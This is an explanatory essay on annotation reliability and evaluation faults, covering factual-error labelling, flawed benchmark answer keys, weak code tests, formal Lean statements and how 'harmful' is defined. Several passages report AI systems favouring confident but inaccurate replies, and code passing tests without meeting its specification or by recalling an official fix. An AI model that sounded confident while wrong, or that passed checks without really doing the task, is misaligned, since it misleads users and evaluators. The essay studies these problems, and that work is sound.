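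Reward models can have a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons for which Anthropic researchers had already chosen the better reply. It picked that reply 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. But it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding reply with misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred an inaccurate account of US elections to a reply in which the assistant said it didn't know and suggested trying Google.

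This example is weaker evidence about annotators than the broken links. Bai and colleagues don't report how their crowdworkers would have judged it. They also point out that people wrote the inaccurate reply, whereas the reward model was trained only on AI-written replies, so it may have failed because the text was unfamiliar.

The reply that admits ignorance makes no false claims about elections, so it is clearly the more accurate one. Calling it the better reply also requires judging that saying nothing useful is preferable to giving three wrong figures alongside some correct information. Many people would agree, but facts such as the number of electors don't settle it.

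#### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) directly tested whether annotators notice factual errors. In their first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI systems. The researchers asked the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

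Crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64, and most about refusals to answer, at 0.94. They even agreed more about whether a text was harmful or offensive than about whether it was factually correct, though harmful texts were so rare that agreeing about them was easy. Hosking and colleagues explain that anyone can spot a refusal, but checking facts takes much more effort. The crowdworkers received £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both texts for the whole list of errors.

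Some crowdworkers also seem to have marked texts as false because they disliked them. To check attention, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that answered a different request. The researchers had told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so they should have marked a correct recipe as accurate even if the user had asked about bicycles. The crowdworkers rightly called these texts irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them.

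A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A developer who collects only overall ratings may therefore learn little about accuracy.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave AI systems hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Because tone might change how many errors the systems made, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. When refusals were excluded, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones.

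The cautious texts are the clearest sign that tone misled people. The researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in texts written in the normal tone, perhaps because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more. The mistakes people make because of tone probably aren't independent of each other, so Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to them.

The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what the experiment was testing, and they acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The systems date from 2023, so their error counts are a poor guide to how often current systems make mistakes. But the result doesn't depend on errors being frequent. As systems make fewer mistakes and write more fluently, an annotator with under three minutes may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

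Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on such labels makes systems sound more confident. Assertiveness and overall rating had a correlation of 0.68, and Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts were rated similarly. They caution that the causation could go either way, because better texts may simply sound more assertive.

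### Experts and faulty answer keys

Giving annotators more time and a search engine doesn't always help. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues collected difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options.

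These accuracy rates imply very low agreement. Suppose two outsiders answer independently, each has a 34% chance of being right on every question, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. They would choose the same answer with a probability of

0.34² + 3 × 0.22² ≈ 26%

Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa would be about 0.01. Two specialists would agree about 46% of the time, for a kappa of 0.28. Real agreement is probably higher, because some questions are easier than others and some wrong options are chosen more often. Still, 0.28 is below the 0.348 that Lv and colleagues measured when experts chose between reports on the arts. So people can agree less on questions with a correct answer than on questions that are partly a matter of taste.

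For questions this hard, developers rely on an answer key, or set of gold labels, instead of a vote, but the key can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions from mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba audited all of them. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the worked solution. AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then made the final decision based on all the evidence.

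| Result of the audit | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as released | 668 | 27% |
| Faulty, then revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The team also recorded faults in the questions, such as a missing condition needed to solve them, and in the worked solutions, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 73%. The team attempted revisions only in fields where experts can reliably confirm an answer, such as mathematics and chemistry. Questions from fields with weaker or more subjective conventions tended to end up in the uncertain group. Some of those may have a correct answer that the reviewers lacked the expertise to confirm.

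After the audit, eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had found a fault in the original question or answer. This is probably because many correct replies had been marked wrong under the original key. However, the reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence. If several models made the same mistake and a reviewer accepted it, the revised key would contain that mistake and the scores would still rise.

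In a smaller review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that required several steps of reasoning. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them, so a physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score 84%. The review excluded questions that only required recalling a fact, which may have a lower error rate.

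Other questions in the review had more than one defensible answer. One involved Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of times it can bear that stress before it breaks. The solver had to choose a maximum number of cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. In one common form of the law, the stress a material can bear is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the number of cycles and b depends on the material. If b is 0.1, choosing one million instead of ten million raises the permitted stress by about 26%. An engineer who chose one million and calculated correctly would therefore be marked wrong. The question would have a single answer if it stated the number of cycles.

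Disagreement can still help researchers find faulty answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several AI models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question where at most one model's answer matched the key. On a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, it found two wrong keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions that nearly every model got wrong were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models hadn't seen.

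When many models' answers differed from a key, that was a reason to check it, and the exam materials then showed whether the key or the models' answers were right. This method misses any wrong key that matches the models' answers. It also works only because someone can solve the statistics problem independently of both the models and the key.

### When a false statement becomes a misleading one

A text can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) asked annotators to distinguish these two problems. AI systems turned structured data, such as weather records or phone specifications, into short texts. Three of the researchers marked and categorized every error in 240 texts.

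In one example from their guidelines, the data lists Aditi Bhagwat as a television actor born in 1981, but a text says that she was born in 1991 and "used to be a popular Indian television actor". The year is incorrect because it contradicts the data. "Popular" and "Indian" are not checkable, because the data doesn't include her popularity or nationality. "Used to be" is misleading, according to the guidelines, because it suggests that she is no longer alive.

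Song and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha in three ways. They compared which words the annotators had marked, how many errors each annotator had found in each text, and how many errors each annotator had found on average for each AI system:

| Category | Words marked | Errors per text | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
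| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

In the top row, agreement varies with the measure even though the standard stays the same. If one annotator marks "5000 mAh" as an error in a phone description and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", they disagree about the words but agree that there is one error. Averaging over many texts also hides cases where one annotator catches an error that another misses. An alpha of 0.81 therefore suggests that the annotators would agree on which system makes more factual errors, but not that they would agree on whether a particular sentence contains one.

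For misleading statements, agreement was close to zero by all three measures. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the same people agreed moderately well on the other categories in the same texts. The rarity of misleading statements may have contributed, but claims that couldn't be checked were probably uncommon too. Two AI judges also differed widely. In the 48 weather reports, GPT-5.1 marked 7 misleading passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 57.

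Song and colleagues conclude that misleading errors are inherently subjective, but whether a sentence misleads readers is partly a factual question. A developer could show the sentence about Bhagwat to a hundred readers and ask whether she is alive. If 60 said no, the developer would know how many held that belief and could compare it with the truth. Someone would still have to decide how many readers must draw the wrong conclusion before the sentence counts as misleading. Without a survey or a threshold, each annotator has to guess how readers will react and decide how much misunderstanding is acceptable.

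In this study too, "incorrect" means only that the text contradicts the data supplied to the AI system. If that data contained the wrong birth year, a text that copied it would pass the check and still be false.

### How well a reply corrects a falsehood

Annotators may also have to judge how well a reply deals with someone else's false statement. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026) studies polite replies to hateful posts that also contain misinformation. One post said that Canada was trying to make it illegal even to protest against "LGBTQ stuff". A fact-checking article explained that the bill in question, from the province of Ontario, would only let the attorney general temporarily prohibit acts of intimidation within 100 metres of certain properties.

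Participants rated how well each reply challenged the post's factual accuracy, from "no attempt made" to "very good". They also rated how well it challenged the stereotype, promoted empathy and discouraged others from agreeing with the post. Kappa was 0.35 for factual accuracy and 0.14 to 0.19 for the other three ratings.

Factual correction had the highest agreement of the four questions on the original scale, but it fell to third when Martone and colleagues merged the options into "good" and "not good". Its kappa dropped to 0.32, while kappa for challenging the stereotype rose from 0.14 to 0.43. The differences between the four questions, including the one between facts and empathy, may therefore reflect how people used the scale as much as how objective the questions were.

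The instructions told participants that every post contained misinformation, so they were not deciding what was true. It is a matter of fact whether a reply describes the Ontario bill accurately and, in most cases, whether it tries to correct the post at all. But whether a correction is "good" or "very good" depends on what the participant expects from one. Some might want a source, while others might prefer a sentence short enough that a hostile reader would finish it.

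### One question, two dates

Some questions are ambiguous even when the facts are clear. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If most annotators accept 1957 as the date of independence, a majority vote discards 1963, even though it also has a historical basis.

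Chua and colleagues describe the two dates as acceptable under different frames. The dates can also be read as answers to different questions. "When did Malaya become independent?" and "When was Malaysia formed?" each have one correct answer. Neither answer depends on the annotator's background, although background may affect which question an annotator thinks she is answering. A vote between the dates would show which reading is more common among the annotators, but it wouldn't be evidence against either date.

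If a developer records only 1957 as the gold label, an annotator from Sabah who answers 1963 will lose marks, even though Sabah was still a British colony in 1957. The developer can avoid this by naming the event in the question, or by accepting replies that give both dates and explain the difference.

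## Code and mathematics

A developer can run a program to see whether it works, so annotators often don't need to judge this by eye. Software can also compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer and check some proofs line by line. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion, but people decide what the software checks, and audits in 2026 found that they had often got this wrong.

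### What passing a test shows

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with tests, includes a request for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reprint an answer by ChatGPT that works essentially like this:

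```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them. The last line then turns the sorted list into a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python, and back into a list.

| First list | Second list | Correct output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
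| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

HumanEval tests the inputs in the top three rows but not the one in the last. The standard version of Python places the numbers of a small set in eight slots, according to the remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to stay in order, but 8 goes in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. Passing the tests shows that the function works on the tested inputs, but the request was for a function that works on any two lists.

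Liu and colleagues wrote software that generates more tests. ChatGPT supplied some initial inputs, and the software altered them (for instance, by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list) and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764. The largest drop in pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each problem. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded set, so weak tests can also misrank models.

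Even 764 tests cover few of the possible inputs. A function that takes three whole numbers between 1 and a million has 10^18 possible inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30,000 years.

A correct program can also fail a test. If the last line of the function above were `return shared`, the function would be correct for any two lists of numbers. But suppose the official solution uses a helper function called `remove_duplicates`, and the test file tries to import it. The corrected function would then fail with an import error before it was tested on any lists, even though the request never mentioned a helper.

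### Tests and specifications

A specification states what a program is supposed to do. A program can pass its tests without meeting its specification, and can meet its specification without being good code:

| Question | Standard | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program pass these tests? | Independent fact | Run them |
| Does it meet the specification? | Set rule | Work out what the specification requires, then compare |
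| Is it good code? | A mixture of facts, set rules and taste | Measure what is measurable and ask people who know the project |

Only the question about tests is fully mechanical. The answer to the question about the specification depends on what its author wrote, which may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues note that problem descriptions often don't state which inputs a function should accept or how it should handle errors. If a specification doesn't cover negative numbers, no output for −3 is right or wrong. The researchers therefore added explicit conditions, such as n > 0, and left out inputs that broke them. They also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, so a program that disagrees with the reference may still be correct.

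The same problems affect larger tasks. SWE-bench gives an AI system a real bug report from an open-source project and asks it to change the code. The tests come from the developers' own fix, and the system can't see them. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests, the description or both in 59.4% of the problems:

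| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | A report asks a diagram tool to read type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The official fix solved three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions one |
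| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Because the audit left out the problems that o3 reliably passed, it was better at finding correct solutions that fail than wrong solutions that pass. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) warns of a similar bias in tests of AI code reviewers. If researchers recheck a label only when the reviewer disagrees with it, corrections can only make the reviewer look more accurate.

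In the example with three bugs, either the tests or the description could be considered at fault. The benchmark's owners could delete the tests for the two unmentioned bugs or add those bugs to the description. Either change would make the problem fair, but the first would require solvers to fix only one bug, while the second would require them to fix all three.

When tests require something the problem description omits, a system may pass only because it has seen the official fix. On one problem whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that, according to the software's release notes, the parameter had been added around that version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

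OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Judging a task is difficult partly because a requirement missing from the description may still be obvious from nearby code, so reviewers have to decide how much a programmer could reasonably infer.

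In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They repaired or discarded 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%, more than twice OpenAI's share. But 247 of these had faults in the grading setup, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. Unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the 731, which is close to OpenAI's lower figure.

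Dan and colleagues checked each rewritten instruction by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix. They kept the new wording only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the wording gave one competent reader enough information, though another correct program might still fail. This check doesn't test whether wrong programs also pass. The team discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak, including one in which a function for reading stored data could always return "false" and still pass.

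### Whether the code is good

Developers of an open-source project also care whether they can maintain new code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes from three projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The AI systems it tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

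Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but didn't meet the specification, because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about details. METR takes the rejections as a sign of subjectivity and adjusts for it by dividing the AI systems' approval rates by 68%. But the maintainers didn't review the same change twice, so the figure doesn't show whether the rejections came from passing moods or lasting differences in standards. A project may also have become stricter since it accepted a change, in which case neither decision was a mistake.

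Some aspects of code quality can be checked objectively. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a passing program may still have, including duplicated logic, fragile assumptions and heavy resource use. Anyone can measure a program's memory use or check its code against a project's style guide. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns some requirements from maintainers' reviews into separate tests. One such test checks that code written for the old output format still works after the change. Many AI-written repairs pass the ordinary tests but fail these. Checking a repair is mechanical once the test exists, but a maintainer first had to decide that old code should keep working.

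*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) leaves more to judgement. An AI judge gives each change 0, 1 or 2 points for clarity, design and fit with the existing code, separately from whether the change meets its requirements. A 0 means a problem serious enough to block the change, and two good maintainers could disagree about which problems are that serious.

### Matching a final answer

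In mathematics, the closest equivalent to a code test is comparing a final answer with an answer key. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and earns one point if the answer is correct. According to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the benchmark uses only problems whose answer is a number or similarly concrete expression, because these are easy to grade.

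A final answer that matches the correct one doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3.

The stored answer can also be wrong, as in the expert question sets discussed earlier. Before it audited FrontierMath, Epoch AI collected errors as it noticed them. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, having found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

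The 2% included only errors that somebody had happened to notice. Errors affected 19 of the 50 hardest problems (38%), compared with 43% of the others. Some errors were outside the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two from January 2026, one in the grading software and the other in a problem statement. Fixing the grader only required rescoring old answers, but Epoch AI had to rerun the models after correcting the statement, because they had been solving a different problem.

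### Proofs and formal statements

A proof gives the reasoning that a final answer leaves out, so a reader can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. Whether a step follows does not depend on the reader's opinion, but readers can miss a gap. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw 11 years later. Mathematicians also skip steps they consider obvious, and how much a proof may skip is partly a convention.

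Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that software can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, and nobody has slipped in an extra assumption, a reader can trust the steps without following them. The reader still has to ask whether the formal statement says what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes several ways in which statements in collections of Lean problems go wrong:

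| Fault in the formal statement | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It omits an assumption that the theorem needs | The statement can be false, and then no proof exists |
| It omits part of the problem, such as "determine when equality occurs" | The problem is easier than intended |
| Its assumptions contradict each other | Any conclusion follows from them |
| It subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) | The meaning can change without an error message |

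The last fault is easy to miss. For ordinary whole numbers, (a − b) + b = a is true. In Lean, however, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If a is 2 and b is 5, then a − b is 0 and (a − b) + b is 5 instead of 2, so the statement is false. Lean applies its own definition correctly, but the person who translated the problem meant ordinary subtraction.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found similar faults in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. Some formal versions added a helpful assumption or asked for a proof only for non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. When the researchers corrected these simplifications, AI systems' accuracy dropped.

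Checking a few lines of formal statement is much less work than checking a long proof, but software can't do it alone. To compare the formal statement with the English one mechanically, somebody would first have to translate the English into formal language, and that translation could contain the same mistake. The same would apply to a formal proof that a program meets its specification. Liu and colleagues call such proofs the ideal way to check AI-written code, but think a general tool for producing them is out of reach.

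### Training on checkable rewards

When software can check a model's answers, developers can train the model on the results of those checks instead of on annotators' labels. The procedure resembles RLHF, but because the software scores each attempt, developers don't need a reward model or a person to judge each one.

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train assistants for simulated companies with written policies. Their system, GRADUS, generates the tasks. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the airline's policy determines whether the assistant should refund the fare or refuse. Software compares the company's database after the attempt with the one that a reference solution produces, and also runs policy checks. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

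advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose successes score 1 and failures 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The model had already learned from examples that passed the same checks, and this additional training raised its success rate from 75% to 80% on airline tasks and from 90% to 97% on telecom tasks.

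The checker is only useful if the reference solution is right. Two annotators therefore reviewed 137 especially hard tasks that GRADUS had generated as a test. They judged whether the reference outcome was what a competent assistant following the policy should produce, and whether a real user would plausibly make the request. Their agreement rates were:

| Domain | Tasks | Correct outcome | Realistic request |
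|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 32 | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Retail | 26 | 100% | 73.1% |
| In-car assistant | 79 | 96.2% | 100% |

For airline and retail tasks, the annotators agreed far more about correctness than about realism, which Ping and colleagues describe as more subjective. For the in-car assistant, they agreed more about realism because neither annotator called any of the requests contrived. Similarly, agreement about correctness was 100% for retail because both annotators accepted every reference outcome.

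As in the *PairPref* check, when the two annotators agreed on airline tasks, it was almost always because both gave the more common answer. At least one annotator declined to call the outcome correct on seven tasks, but both declined on only one. At least one called the request contrived on 13 tasks, but they never both said this about the same task. They agreed more often on which outcomes to reject in the in-car tasks, where both rejected six of the nine outcomes that at least one rejected.

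Both questions have a standard. The correct outcome depends on the company's set policy, which the annotators had read. Whether real users make such requests is a factual question, and an airline could look for similar requests in its customer records. The annotators were guessing without those records, so their lower agreement on realism doesn't show that realism is a matter of taste.

Checkable rewards have replaced human labels for some tasks but not for others in the same system. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described the training of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported using rule-based checks for mathematics and code, but reward models trained on preferences to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. No comparable checker existed for the remaining tasks. Some of them, such as judging a dose of medicine, still have a correct answer, but software can't reliably check it.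 Others are a matter of taste, so a better checker wouldn't help. Developers can write criteria for a good reply and have a model score it, but then the label depends on who chose the criteria.

A checker doesn't guarantee correct labels. If the reward came only from HumanEval's original tests, ChatGPT's incorrect function for finding shared elements would receive the full reward, and training would make the mistake more likely.

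## Harmlessness

"Is this reply harmful?" can mean at least four things: whether the reply would injure somebody, breaks the developer's policy, would offend people, or is morally wrong. Injury is an independent fact, though it often lies in the future. A policy is a set rule, and offence is a fact about people. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have a standard at all and, if so, what kind.

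### One medicine, four questions

Suppose a user with back pain asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams, but the developer's policy forbids the chatbot from giving doses.

| Reply | Could it injure the user? | Does it break the policy? | Would most people find it offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 6 grams" | Yes, if she follows it | Yes | No |
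| "Up to 4 grams" | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| "Up to 4 grams, but try losing some weight, you slob" | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| "Please ask a pharmacist" | Unlikely | No | No |

An annotator who takes "harmful" to mean dangerous will flag only the 6-gram reply. One who takes it to mean against the policy will flag every reply that gives a dose, and one who takes it to mean offensive will flag only the insult. Their labels conflict on three of the four replies, although none of them has made a mistake.

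An annotator can look up the maximum dose, but she has to forecast whether the 6-gram reply will injure anyone. That depends on whether users follow the advice, for how many days, and how healthy their livers are. If 10,000 people receive the reply, 5% of them follow it for long enough to matter, and 2% of those are injured, the reply causes ten injuries. The true number doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but an annotator who sees only the text has to guess it, and also has to guess what would happen with a different reply. The correct figure of 4 grams could still lead to an overdose if the user is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. A user who is told to ask a pharmacist but can't reach one may choose a dangerous dose on her own.

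The answer to the policy question changes when the developer rewrites the policy. If the policy lets the chatbot repeat the dose printed on the packet, only the 6-gram reply breaks it. Laws are also set rules, and they vary by country. American shops sell melatonin, a sleep aid, over the counter, but in Britain it requires a prescription. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, therefore has annotators judge replies within the legal and social context of a particular place. They decide whether a reply encourages or enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger, and judge its cultural appropriateness separately. This separates offence from safety, but the safety judgement still covers both injury and illegality. For example, advising a London shopkeeper to sell melatonin would encourage an illegal act that is perhaps not very dangerous.

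The developer has to ask people to find out whether the remark about weight is offensive, so Coyne treats annotators' answers about offensiveness as evidence of what a community thinks. Two annotators could agree on all the facts about the injuries, the policy and the offence and still disagree on the moral question of whether the company does wrong by letting its chatbot discuss doses.

### Narrowing the question or leaving it open

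OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with this ambiguity in opposite ways. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They point out that a toxic text could do harm in a public chatbot but could help someone train a system to detect toxic texts. Their annotators had little context because the prompts came partly from customers trying out the model on a test page, not from finished products.

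The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an output contains sexual or violent content, denigrates a protected class, or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. An annotator can usually tell whether a text contains violence without predicting what anyone will do with it. But that doesn't establish whether the text could lead to injury. A history of the First World War contains a lot of violence but is unlikely to injure its readers, and the 6-gram reply could lead to injury even though it contains no violence.

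Another of the team's flags, "gives harmful advice", would cover the 6-gram reply. To apply it, the annotator again has to predict what would happen if someone followed the advice, but she no longer has to guess whether the text will end up in a chatbot or in a training set for a toxicity detector.

Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers interpret "harmful" as they saw fit. They hoped that a varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset they had checked more closely. Leaving the word open lets crowdworkers point out kinds of harm the researchers didn't think to list, but different crowdworkers may then be answering different questions.

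According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, crowdworkers understood the task in very different ways. Some tried to get the system to discuss violent crime, while another asked what it would write with the letters in alphabet soup. The auditors sorted the prompts by topic and found racist language, theft, pranks, privacy and drugs, as well as a group they called irrelevant. The dataset doesn't record how serious each case is, so a comparison about soup counts as much as one about a violent crime.

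The auditors also classified about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 43.7% of these harmful and 44.5% unhelpful, for instance because the reply was nonsense. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, because the system refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. The crowdworkers needn't have made a mistake in any of these cases, since they only had to choose the less harmful of two replies.

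### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

A developer can also write a detailed definition and tell annotators to follow it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tests how much difference this makes. It distinguishes descriptive annotation, which collects annotators' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one belief set out in the guidelines.

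The researchers took 200 Twitter posts from an older dataset in which three annotators had judged whether each post was hateful. They used only posts that had split those annotators two to one, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against. They then recruited 60 crowdworkers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same posts in the same order, but the instructions differed:

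| Group | Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful, and disregard what others might think | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech in the full guidelines, and disregard your feelings | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Say whether it meets the criteria, which are that it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members | 72.50% | 0.15 |

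The kappas allow a check on whether lopsided labels explain the difference. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

chance agreement = (agreement rate − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement was similar in all three groups, at about 67% for the group giving its own view, 71% for the group with detailed rules and 68% for the group with a short definition. The rarer label therefore made up about a fifth of the labels in each group. The groups differed more in how often their members actually agreed. Two people giving their own views disagreed on about 26% of the posts, compared with about 6% for two people with the detailed rules.

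Annotators given the short definition answered the same question as those given detailed rules, but they agreed no better than people who were giving their own views. The posts that divided one low-agreement group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to fall back on their own opinions. The short definition, for example, left them to decide what counted as "abusive".

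The detailed rules produced high agreement without any independent fact about which posts are hateful. If another company wrote equally detailed rules that also counted insults against football fans as hate speech, its annotators might agree just as often but give some of the same posts the opposite label. Both sets of labels could be correct under their own company's rules, and the agreement wouldn't show which rules were better.

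A kappa of 0.78 also doesn't prove that the annotators applied the rule correctly, because they could all have misread the same clause. It does show that some disagreement remained. When annotators apply a rule, Röttger and colleagues treat each disagreement as a sign that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower released in 2021, ran to 300 pages, but even long guidelines leave gaps. For example, a ban on "offensive language" may not specify whether a teacher can quote a slur to explain its history. Whoever fills that gap has to decide whether avoiding the slur or explaining its history matters more, and people with different values may decide differently.

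The researchers asked for opinions and got a variety of them, so the low kappa for personal views isn't a sign of bad work. They interpret the low kappa as evidence of varied beliefs, and describe hate speech as having no single objective truth. The experiment alone can't establish either claim. No crowdworker labelled the same post twice, so their labels can't show whether some were guessing, and people also disagree about questions that have a correct answer. Every post had divided earlier annotators, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.

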